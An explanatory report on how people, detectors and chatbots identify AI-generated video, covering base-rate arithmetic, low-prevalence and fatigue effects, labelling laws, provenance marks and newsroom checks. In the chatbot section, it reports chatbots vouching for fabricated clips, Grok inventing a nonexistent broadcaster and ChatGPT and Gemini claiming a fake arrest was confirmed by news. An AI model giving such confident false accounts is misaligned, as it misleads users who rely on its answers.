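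Tan, Lan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve detection software by training skills needed to spot temporal inconsistencies. In *VIDEOVERITAS*, they argue that AI models reason well about video but perceive small details poorly. Before training their model to detect generated clips, they rewarded it for following objects through a video and for counting circles, squares and triangles that appeared for varying lengths of time. They report that this improved detection and made the model more likely to examine a scene object by object. Counting practice might help human reviewers in the same way, but the experiments trained only software.

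### Asking a chatbot

Many people who doubt a video ask a general chatbot about it. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots in *AI Fools Itself*, a study for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make 20 clips of events that never happened. For each clip, they asked every chatbot "is this real" and, separately, "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot. An answer counted as a failure if the chatbot vouched for the video or declined to judge.

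| Chatbot | Failures, no visible watermark | Failures, visible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The chatbots did well mainly when Sora's logo was visible. Even then, Grok identified one watermarked clip as a segment from "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist. The chatbots rarely warned users that they couldn't detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. An OpenAI representative confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't detect AI-generated content.

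The test included no real videos, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score. The 40 answers also covered only 20 clips. The results are for chatbots as of January 2026, and these products change quickly. But the overconfidence is a more general problem. *Can You Trust What You See?* tested people and AI models on the kind of images that might serve as legal evidence. People answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time, while the AI models did so in nine of 5,600 answers.

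### When reviewers see the software's verdict

People and programs fail on different clips, so using both ought to work better than using either alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* cites a 2022 deepfake study by Groh and colleagues, which found that people and detectors made different errors and that groups of people with a detector's help could perform better.

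Experiments on other tasks show two ways that help from software can go wrong. The first is that people overrule software that is more accurate than they are. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw a program's prediction before deciding whether someone was lying. With a program that was right 90% of the time, they were right 76% of the time, but would have reached 89% by always agreeing with it. With a weak program, they scored 57%, no better than the program.

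The second failure is to accept the software's output without checking it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked automation. A newsroom that requires reviewers to write a justification each time they disagree with a detector may get fewer disagreements and more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which journalists relied too heavily on imperfect detection tools.

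A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which the lie-detection paper summarises, found that working with AI tends to help where people are better than the AI alone and to hurt where the AI is better. This is hard to apply to generated video because a reviewer who opens an unknown file can't tell which is the case. Viewers were better than all nine detectors on Grok Imagine clips but worse than all nine on LTX clips made from real pictures.

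It may be safer to collect the two judgements separately and combine them afterwards, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes for human and AI decisions in general. If a person and a detector make independent errors, the best combination of their judgements has

combined d-prime = √(person's d-prime² + detector's d-prime²)

In the talking-person test, viewers had a d-prime of 0.77, and GenD-PE's overall AUC of 69.7% corresponds to about 0.73. Combining the two would give a d-prime of 1.06 and raise balanced accuracy from about 65% for people alone to about 70%. This estimate is optimistic because GenD-PE was the best of nine detectors on these same clips, and because the formula for combining viewer and detector needs a graded confidence rating from the viewer, not a yes or no.

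It also assumes that the software doesn't tend to miss the same fakes as people, and some software does. On the 633 crisis clips that fooled all five people, Gemini caught 34.3% of the fakes, compared with 49.9% for an ordinary set of clips from the same mix of generators. It also called about a quarter of the matching real clips fake.

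## Reviewing large volumes in which generated video is rare

In most detection tests, about half the clips are generated. In a newsroom's inbox or a platform's moderation queue, the share could be one in 20 or one in 200, so a much larger share of "generated" verdicts would be wrong. People may also judge clips differently when fakes are rare or the shift is long. The evidence on rarity and fatigue comes from studies of overall detection of fake video or of searches for objects in still pictures. Nobody seems to have measured whether either makes people worse at noticing temporal inconsistencies.

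### How often a flag is right

Suppose a reviewer flags every clip they believe is generated. The share of those flags that are right depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the prevalence P:

share of flags that are right = (H × P) / (H × P + F × (1 − P))

The share of a reviewer's flags that are correct is the number of generated clips flagged divided by the total number of clips flagged. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives an example of software that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of real items. If 1% of the items are synthetic, about 48% of its flags are correct.

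The students who judged crisis footage in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* flagged 60.3% of generated clips and 22.8% of real ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 clips were generated, reviewers would catch about 30 and miss 20. They would also flag about 217 of the 950 real clips, so only 12% of their flags would be right.

| Prevalence | Right flags per 1,000 clips | Wrong flags per 1,000 clips | Share of flags that are right |
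|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (roughly the students' test) | 543 | 23 | 96% |
| 50% | 302 | 114 | 73% |
| 5% | 30 | 217 | 12% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 227 | 1.3% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. At a prevalence of 5%, someone has to check about eight flagged clips to find one fake, and at 0.5%, about 76.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when generated video is rare. If 5% of the clips were generated, the students would judge 76% of all clips correctly, while a reviewer who called every clip real would score 95% without detecting any generated video.

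The odds that a flagged clip is generated are H / F times the odds before review. For these students H / F is about 2.6, so odds of 1 to 19 become 2.6 to 19. Lewis and colleagues use the same formula to model a single viewer, and point out that a viewer who can only guess learns nothing from their own verdict. A verdict of "real" is also weak evidence. The students would pass 753 clips, including the 20 generated ones they missed, so 2.6% of passed clips are generated, compared with 5% before review.

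Most of the other tests give worse results. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people flagged 57% of generated videos and 36% of real ones. At those rates, if 5% of the videos under review were generated, about 8% of flags would be right.

### What a stricter threshold gains and loses

A reviewer can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before flagging a clip. The students' two rates give a d-prime of about 1.0, and the bell-curve formula predicts the results at other thresholds. The table again assumes 1,000 clips, 50 of them generated.

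| Threshold | Generated clips caught | Real clips wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose enough to catch 90% of fakes | 45 | 578 | 7% |
| The students' own | 30 | 217 | 12% |
| Flags 10% of real clips | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Flags 5% of real clips | 13 | 48 | 22% |
| Flags 1% of real clips | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Even the strictest reviewer in the table misses nine in ten fakes, and two out of three of that reviewer's flags are wrong. Reviewers would need a d-prime of about 2.1 to catch 60% of the fakes with half their flags correct, or about 3.0 at a prevalence of 0.5%.

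*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of a strict threshold. The researchers showed 200 people speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, some with altered lips and a synthetic voice, and asked only what came to mind. People voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. If 5% of the videos were fake, 22% of those suspicions would be right, but two thirds of the fakes would be missed.

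Sending every flagged clip to a second reviewer also helps less than it seems to. If the two reviewers made independent mistakes at the students' rates, they would both flag 18 fakes and 49 real clips, so 27% of the clips flagged twice would be fake. In practice people tend to misjudge the same clips, so the gain would be smaller.

Better evidence would help reviewers more than a stricter threshold. Suppose reviewers flagged a clip only when they could name an object that changed impossibly within one unbroken shot, and that this caught 20% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of real clips. If 5% of 1,000 clips were fake, reviewers would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about five. These rates are invented, and they imply a d-prime of 1.7, well above the students'. But the example shows what reviewers would gain if temporal inconsistencies were as rare in real footage as they should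 be. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to ask people to mark errors in real clips.

### People miss more when targets are rare

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates change with prevalence, although the calculations so far assume that they stay the same. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered displays somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. When half the displays contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets, but when 1% did, they missed 30%. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

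*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. If this holds for video, reviewers whose queues contain few fakes will raise fewer false alarms and miss more fakes, moving towards the bottom of the threshold table. The true shift in how much evidence people need may be smaller than the average reported, because shifts were larger in smaller studies, which can be a sign of publication bias. The meta-analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

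One objection is that people often see the rare target but press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of up to 18 objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
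| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People took less than three seconds per display on average, so they got into a rhythm of answering "absent". Someone who spends half a minute on a clip is less likely to make that kind of slip. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a 2003 radiology study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

Slips probably aren't the whole explanation, though. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised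 false alarms.

Slowing down may fail because a searcher can miss a rare target either by stopping too soon or by looking at it and requiring too much evidence to recognise it. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, a 2024 paper on moving displays, favours the second explanation. Moving displays are the closest laboratory parallel to video, and if the explanation applies there too, more time per clip wouldn't fully restore the hit rate. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. If it is right, shorter sessions or more varied work might help reviewers more than extra time would.

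The bursts may work for professionals. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a study in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Banned items were scarce in all but the fourth set. They were better at finding banned items in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

How rare each kind of error is could also affect whether reviewers notice it. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a mobile game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The items also differed in appearance from one another, which could explain some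 of the gap. Still, if 5% of clips are generated and one in 50 of those shows an object multiplying, a reviewer will see that error about once in 1,000 clips. Reviewers may be least prepared to notice the errors that would best justify flagging a clip.

### Tests with rare fakes

Two experiments varied the share of fakes among videos, and they found opposite shifts. Neither used fully generated clips.

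Josephs, Fosco and Oliva showed people silent 12-second clips of faces, some of them altered by AI, and told them after each answer whether it was right (*Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, 2024). When half the clips were fake, people caught 73.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 28.1% of the real clips. A second group, for whom 20% of the clips were fake, caught 54.8%. As in the search studies, this group was more reluctant to say "fake", but its ability to tell fake clips from real ones wasn't significantly different. If that ability had been exactly the same, the second group would have wrongly flagged about 14% of the real clips.

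Josephs and colleagues suggest that groups resist the effect, because the majority verdict on each clip was right 82% of the time when fakes were rare and 84% when they weren't. This is weak evidence because, if 80% of the clips in the first condition were real, a group that called every clip real would have scored 80%.

Distraction and poor picture quality made people worse at telling real clips from fake ones, which changing the threshold for calling a clip fake cannot fix. People who had to count digits while watching caught 67.4% of the fakes, and those who watched heavily compressed clips caught 65.5%.

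Software that exaggerated the flaws in fake faces, so that the faces rippled and warped, almost removed the effect of rarity. With it, people caught 94.9% of the fakes when only 20% of clips were fake. But the researchers distorted only clips they already knew were fake, so the figure shows what reviewers could do with a detector that never made mistakes.

In the experiment with the opposite result, Groh and colleagues gave 1,006 people 20 political speeches each, as transcripts, sound, silent video or video with sound. Either four or 16 of the speeches were fake, but participants didn't know the number and got no feedback. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. But people who saw four fakes correctly identified fake speeches 5.8 percentage points more often, and real speeches 7.2 points less often, than people who saw 16.

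Feedback may explain the difference. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. They also describe experiments in which people who classified items one at a time without feedback counted more items as belonging to a category as its members became rarer. Groh's participants may simply have expected a fair number of fakes and mistaken real items for them.

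Like Groh's participants, moderators and journalists rarely learn at once whether a verdict was right. If they behave the same way, rarity would add to their false alarms. But 20 speeches are too few for anyone to learn that fakes are rare, and someone who has passed thousands of real clips may react differently. The lowest share of fakes in either experiment was 20%, far above the 2% to 5% typical of the search studies. Nobody has shown which way reviewers' thresholds move when only one clip in 100 or 1,000 is generated.

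### Long shifts

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth later had air force observers in a laboratory watch a clock-like hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance also fell after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and some employers limit continuous screening because of it.

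Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of the vigilance decrement in real work. Two studies of radar operators had conflicting results. In the third, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour did as well as those who worked for 20 minutes. In the fourth, Norwegian radiologists found about 5% fewer cancers over their first 100 cases, but also made 19% fewer false alarms.

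Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then examined the work of 360 specialists who read breast scans from more than a million women in England. The specialists detected cancer equally well throughout 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. Over those cases, the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In part of the data, two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, and both became quicker and called back fewer women as they went, so harder cases at the start of a batch can't explain the pattern.

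The specialists seem to have raised their threshold as they worked without detecting fewer cancers. They could do so because they began by recalling many women with only slight signs of disease. Reviewers of generated video can't do the same, because every cut in false alarms in the threshold table also reduces hits. The specialists also set their own pace and took breaks when they liked, so the result may not apply to a moderator with a quota.

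The evidence on fake video covers only minutes of viewing. Groh and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy over 20 speeches without feedback, and a slight improvement over 32 in a separate experiment with feedback. No published test seems to have followed reviewers of fake video through a full shift. Each student in the crisis-footage test judged about 2,700 clips in random order, so researchers could look for changes over a longer period, without new participants, by comparing the students' first few hundred answers with their last.

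### Estimating how common generated video is

An organisation may want to find the generated clips in a stream, or it may only want to know how many there are. For the second purpose, reviewers can judge a random sample, and the organisation can correct the result for their mistakes. The share of clips they flag, A, is made up of right and wrong flags:

A = H × P + F × (1 − P)

Solving for prevalence gives

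P = (A − F) / (H − F)

In the worked queue, the students would flag 247 of 1,000 clips, or about 25%, which overestimates the share that is generated. Correcting for their error rates gives (0.247 − 0.228) / (0.603 − 0.228), or about 5%, which is the true share. The correction doesn't identify the generated clips or change the verdict on any of them. Of the 50 generated clips, 30 are among the 247 flagged and 20 are among the 753 passed.

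The corrected estimate is also imprecise because it depends on a small difference between A and F. With 1,000 clips, the margin of error from chance alone is about seven percentage points either way, so an estimate of 5% is compatible with there being no generated video. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 51,000 clips, or about 1,800 if reviewers never made mistakes.

A larger sample won't correct an estimate based on the wrong error rates. If the students' true false-alarm rate on the sampled clips were 21.8% instead of 22.8%, the estimated prevalence would rise from 5% to 7.5%. An error of that size is much larger than a prevalence of 0.5%. Using the 36% false-alarm rate that Sarfraz and colleagues measured would give a negative prevalence, which shows that their rate doesn't apply to this sample. The estimate is less sensitive to the hit rate, but the students' hit rate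 ranged from 40.7% to 75.8% depending on the generator, and using those two figures instead of the average gives estimates of about 10.5% and 3.5%.

The rates therefore have to come from the same reviewers, working on the same kind of material under the same conditions. One way to get them is to slip clips of known origin into the queue without telling the reviewers. Airport security does something similar by adding simulated threats to X-ray images. Footage from before video generators existed can supply the real clips, as long as its age doesn't give it away. The generated clips are harder to choose because the organisation has to guess which models people are using. Adding too many generated clips would also make fakes less rare in the queue, which might change how the reviewers judge everything else.

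## Human review in labelling rules, platforms and newsrooms

When generated video is rare and people check every clip by eye, most of the clips they flag are real, so lawmakers have looked for other methods. Because whoever makes a video with AI knows its origin, the laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 put most of the duty to disclose on that person or on the company that runs the generator. People still judge clips by eye in a few cases: when a company decides whether its own clip could mislead, when a platform doubts an uploader's word, and when a journalist receives an unmarked clip. None of these rules requires anyone to look for temporal inconsistencies. They concern a clip's origin, so evidence on overall detection is more relevant to them than evidence on noticing inconsistencies.

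### The European Union's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who offer AI systems, to put a machine-readable mark in everything their generators make. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must tell viewers when a clip is a deep fake. The Act's definition of a deep fake covers both face swaps and realistic generated video.

Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add their marks, but gave deployers no extra time to add visible labels. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

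Two large groups have no duty to label. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt private individuals who post deep fakes on social media for purely personal reasons, but not people who regularly earn money from doing so. A platform that only hosts other people's clips isn't a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require it to question uploaders or check their answers. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and the separate Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to reduce the risks their services create. A hobbyist's generated clip of a flood can therefore reach millions of people without a visible label and without anyone breaking Article 50.

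Deployers already know that a clip is generated, so they have to judge whether it would pass as authentic. The Commission tells them to consider everyone likely to see it, including children and older people, and a clip can count as a deep fake even if only part of that audience would believe it. Scenes that defy nature, such as a dragon or an elephant driving a car, fall outside the rule if they have no potential to mislead.

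A temporal inconsistency probably wouldn't qualify a clip for that exemption. A ball that passes through a hole half its width breaks the laws of physics, but a viewer who misses the error can still be misled. The Commission doesn't discuss such a case, so this is an inference. People also greatly overestimate how noticeable changes in a video are, so a deployer who has spotted a flaw may wrongly assume that the audience will see it too. Labelling every realistic clip is therefore the safer course.

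A publisher can legally leave AI-written text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, but must label a deep fake video even if an editor has checked it.

The EU also has a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. Tech Policy Press describes the first draft as relying on both human oversight and automated tools to identify deep fakes. In the final version, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the commitment on internal processes covers documentation, staff awareness, checks on labels and responses to well-supported complaints. It doesn't call for a person to classify each clip.

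The final code is more exact about what viewers should see. A video label must show the letters "AI" at the start, after interruptions such as advertisements, and at regular intervals where possible. The repetition is meant to reach people who join late and to keep the label in screenshots and short extracts.

### China and India ask more of platforms

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that run generators must add visible labels and record a clip's origin in the file's metadata, and people who upload generated content must declare it. Platforms must then label clips according to the strength of the evidence. They label a clip as generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected if there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform itself finds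 other traces of generation.

India notified its amended IT rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later (Nishith Desai Associates, 2026). Before content goes live, large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether it is synthetic, verify the answer and label it if it is (SCC Online, 2026). Outlook Business' *AI Labelling, Quicker Takedowns* adds that platforms must embed permanent metadata or a unique identifier in synthetic content and must not let users remove the label. Routine edits, such as colour correction, don't count as synthetic.

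| | European Union | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older generators | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Who adds the visible label | Professional users, for deep fakes | Generator companies and platforms | Large platforms |
| Hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the code | Metadata | Permanent metadata or a unique identifier |
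| Must platforms check uploaders? | No | They must check metadata and look at other traces | Yes, before publication |

India's rule is the most likely to create work for human reviewers. Software can confirm a declaration if the file carries a mark. If the uploader denies using AI and there is no mark, the platform must rely on its detectors and staff. If most uploads are real and staff make errors at the rates measured on crisis footage, they would contradict many more honest uploaders than dishonest ones.

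DW reports that Indian platforms also have three hours, down from 36, to remove content when the authorities order it. The order rests on the content being illegal, so the platform doesn't have to establish whether a clip is AI-generated. But three hours leaves little time to check whether an official has mistaken real footage for a fake.

### What a provenance mark can show

A provenance mark records how a file was made. One kind is signed metadata, a note stored alongside the picture with a digital signature that lets software detect whether anyone has altered the note. The most common standard is C2PA. The other kind is a watermark, a pattern in the picture itself that viewers can't see but a matching program can read. Google's version is SynthID.

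Metadata can hold exact details, such as the name of the generator and the time, but a screen recording doesn't keep it. A watermark is harder to separate from the picture, but it usually holds less information, and heavy processing can damage it. Bontcheva and colleagues conclude that in most cases no single technique is effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems. Their code therefore requires both metadata and a watermark for video.

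Companies that sign the code must also offer a free tool for reading their marks, with unlimited checks for journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The tool must show which kind of mark it found. Users can download a signed record with the time and a hash, a short string calculated from the file, so a newsroom can later prove which copy it tested.

However, each tool normally reads only its own company's marks. A fact-checker with a clip of unknown origin may have to try several tools, and a negative result from Google's does not rule out that the clip was made with Sora. Bontcheva and colleagues describe one solution, a shared "signpost" mark that shows which tool to use. Massin (2026) writes in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Google is also working with other companies, including OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA.

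Visible marks are easy to remove. Sora puts a small moving logo on its videos, and Chomnalez and Marchl erased it from all 20 of their clips with a free online tool. Several companies offered such tools soon after Sora's launch. Invisible marks did better in a much smaller test, in which Google's Gemini recognised all five images from Google's own generator after their visible watermarks were removed. But the test used still images, and five are too few to show how often the method fails.

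Many companies that make video generators also haven't signed the code. A European Commission (2026) list shows 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, 103 of them for the section on marking. It includes Google and OpenAI but not the companies behind most of the other generators in the detection tests, such as Runway, Kling, Seedance, Wan, LTX, Hailuo and Grok Imagine. The law still applies to these companies if they offer their systems in the EU, and they can mark videos without signing. Runway, for example, attaches C2PA metadata to everything its generator makes, though it admits that the standard isn't infallible.

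Open models leave a wider gap. Under the European Commission's reading of the Act, a developer who releases only a free, open component, not a complete AI system, has no marking duty. The duty falls on whoever builds a system with the component. People who run the model at home for fun have no duty to label the results, and anyone who wants to deceive can leave out the marking step.

The talking-person clips that viewers found hardest to recognise as AI-generated came from an open model, LTX 2.3. Some of the clips most likely to reach a newsroom unmarked may therefore be among the hardest to spot by eye.

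### What platforms do

The large video services combine uploaders' declarations, marks in the file, detection software and human moderators. YouTube, TikTok and Meta all require uploaders to disclose realistic AI-made video, and all three can add a label themselves. Meta announced its approach to identifying and labelling AI content in February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Its more recent detection tool is a research demonstration that checks whether an image came from Meta AI, so it wouldn't help with a video made with another company's AI.

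Independent tests from 2025 found that labels were often missing. The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its signed metadata to eight social platforms that October. Only YouTube told viewers about the clip's origin, and only in the description, where many people wouldn't look. In an audit published the same autumn, the news outlet Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. These tests predate the Indian and EU rules, so platforms may do better now. The tests measured whether the labelling systems worked, not how often moderators misjudged the clips they reviewed.

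When labels are this unreliable, a missing label is weak evidence that a clip is real. The table shows the chance that an unlabelled clip is generated, assuming that 5% of all clips are generated and that platforms never mistakenly label a real clip as generated.

| Share of generated clips that carry a label | Chance that an unlabelled clip is generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
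| 90% | 0.5% |

If half of AI-generated videos were labelled, a missing label would lower the chance that a video is AI-generated from 5% to 2.6%, about as much as a verdict of "real" from one of the students who judged crisis footage. Labels would have to become much more common before their absence could reassure anyone.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, has criticised both the company's rules and the way its moderators apply them. In February 2024 it ruled on a video of President Joe Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest. Someone had looped the clip to make it look like inappropriate touching. The Board agreed that the video didn't break Meta's rules, which then covered only AI-made video of people saying things they hadn't said, but it called those rules incoherent and recommended labels for altered media. The video used real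 frames and no AI, so a reviewer who looked only for signs of AI generation would have passed it.

In a June 2025 decision, the Board ordered Meta to remove a post advertising an online game, in which AI had made the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário appear to endorse the game. The Board found that Meta's ordinary reviewers weren't allowed to enforce the ban on impersonating famous people in scams. In this case, that restriction mattered more than how well reviewers could spot fakes. The Board also recommended that Meta give them specific signs to look for, such as watermarks, metadata or a mismatch between sound and picture.

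### How a newsroom checks a suspicious clip

Fact-checkers usually leave visual errors until last. A typical check has five steps:

1. **Source.** The journalist searches with still frames to find the earliest copy, looks at what else the account has posted, and asks the uploader for the original file, which may still have its marks.
2. **Place.** The journalist compares buildings, road signs and hills with maps, satellite pictures and street photographs.
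3. **Time.** Shadows, weather records and details such as shop fronts or election posters can confirm or rule out the claimed date.
4. **Other footage.** If many people were present, other phones or security cameras should have recorded the same event.
5. **Visual errors.** The journalist steps through the clip, follows each object and checks whether anything changes that shouldn't.

The first four steps also catch real footage with a false caption, which contains no generation errors to find. But image-to-video generation weakens the second step. A clip that starts from a real photograph of a street will match the street, so a correct location isn't enough to verify it. The clips in the crisis-footage test started from real frames, so a journalist would have needed to check the time, the source or other footage to expose them.

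Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, tested whether AI models could do a similar job. They made 222 misleading videos by inserting generated material into real footage, or by cutting, reordering and combining real clips. They kept only videos in which two strong AI models couldn't identify the manipulation by viewing alone. Nine models then searched the web for related footage and tried to explain what was false.

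The best, GPT-5.5, found 61% of the false points but fully explained only 43% of the videos. Its success depended heavily on the kind of manipulation:

| Manipulation | False points found by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Other footage added to make an event look bigger or smaller | 99% |
| Real footage put in a false context | 88% |
| Real events shown in a different order | 55% |
| Generated segment inserted | 17% |
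| Object added, removed or replaced by AI | 14% |
| Face swapped | 11% |

Searching for other footage therefore worked well for misused real video and badly for AI-made material. Yu and colleagues found that models often mistook AI-generated content for edited footage, focused on irrelevant details or stopped searching too soon. The results don't show how professional fact-checkers would do, since none took part. Every video was misleading, so the test also couldn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag videos that weren't.

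Reordering events also creates a temporal problem, even though every frame is genuine. One kind of edit in the collection swaps two actions so that a victim's retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack. The laboratory studies suggest that viewers rarely notice an unexpected change of order, so the original recording probably gives reviewers much better evidence than careful viewing of the edited one.

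A careless search for context can also mislead. When Chomnalez and Marchl showed chatbots a Sora clip of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini replied that the event, which never happened, was consistent with news sources or confirmed by them. A fact-checker needs to see the news report itself, and preferably its footage, before treating it as confirmation.

A temporal inconsistency is sometimes enough to show that a video is AI-generated. In July 2025, a TikTok clip styled as night footage from a home security camera showed rabbits bouncing on a trampoline. It drew more than 200 million views, and many people said they had believed it. A few seconds in, one of the rabbits vanishes, which became the most widely cited proof that AI had made the clip. Checking the location or looking for other footage was of little use, because a dark garden has few landmarks and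 nobody would expect a second camera. The disappearance was strong evidence because the camera didn't move and the shot had no cut that could explain it.

The clip was harmless, though, and anyone could replay it as often as they liked. In a chaotic street scene, a person who seems to vanish may have walked behind someone else.

### Whether looking for errors is still worthwhile

Runway argues that detection is no longer an adequate basis for trust, and other tests support much of its argument. A newsroom that published short clips because an ordinary viewer judged them real would often be wrong.

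The opposing view is that visible errors are still useful evidence and that people have to judge the context. The rabbit clip supports the point about errors, and the Biden video supports the point about context, since the file's origin would not have shown that the loop was misleading. Bontcheva and colleagues make the related point that viewers can learn from a label that AI made or altered a clip, but not whether they can trust it. A charity's labelled reconstruction of a flood might be accurate, while an unlabelled clip of a real flood might come from a different year.

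The two views conflict less if reviewers give more weight to finding an error than to finding none. An object that disappears in plain view during an unbroken shot is good evidence of generation or editing, even if most viewers miss it. Finding no error is weak evidence that a clip is real, because viewers overlook many errors and the best generators make fewer. Similarly, a valid provenance mark from a generator is strong evidence that a clip was generated, but a clip without one could be real, come from an open model that adds no mark, or have lost its mark when someone recorded it from a screen.

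Neither method can therefore show that footage is real. Some cameras now sign their recordings, which could help, but the signature is as easily lost as other metadata. For most clips, a newsroom still needs evidence from outside the video, such as the original file from an identifiable witness or a second recording from another angle. Fact-checkers already look for these before they examine the frames, and the search is still useful. Better generators make it more important to confirm that the second recording came from a different person, because someone who can generate one view of an event can try to generate another.
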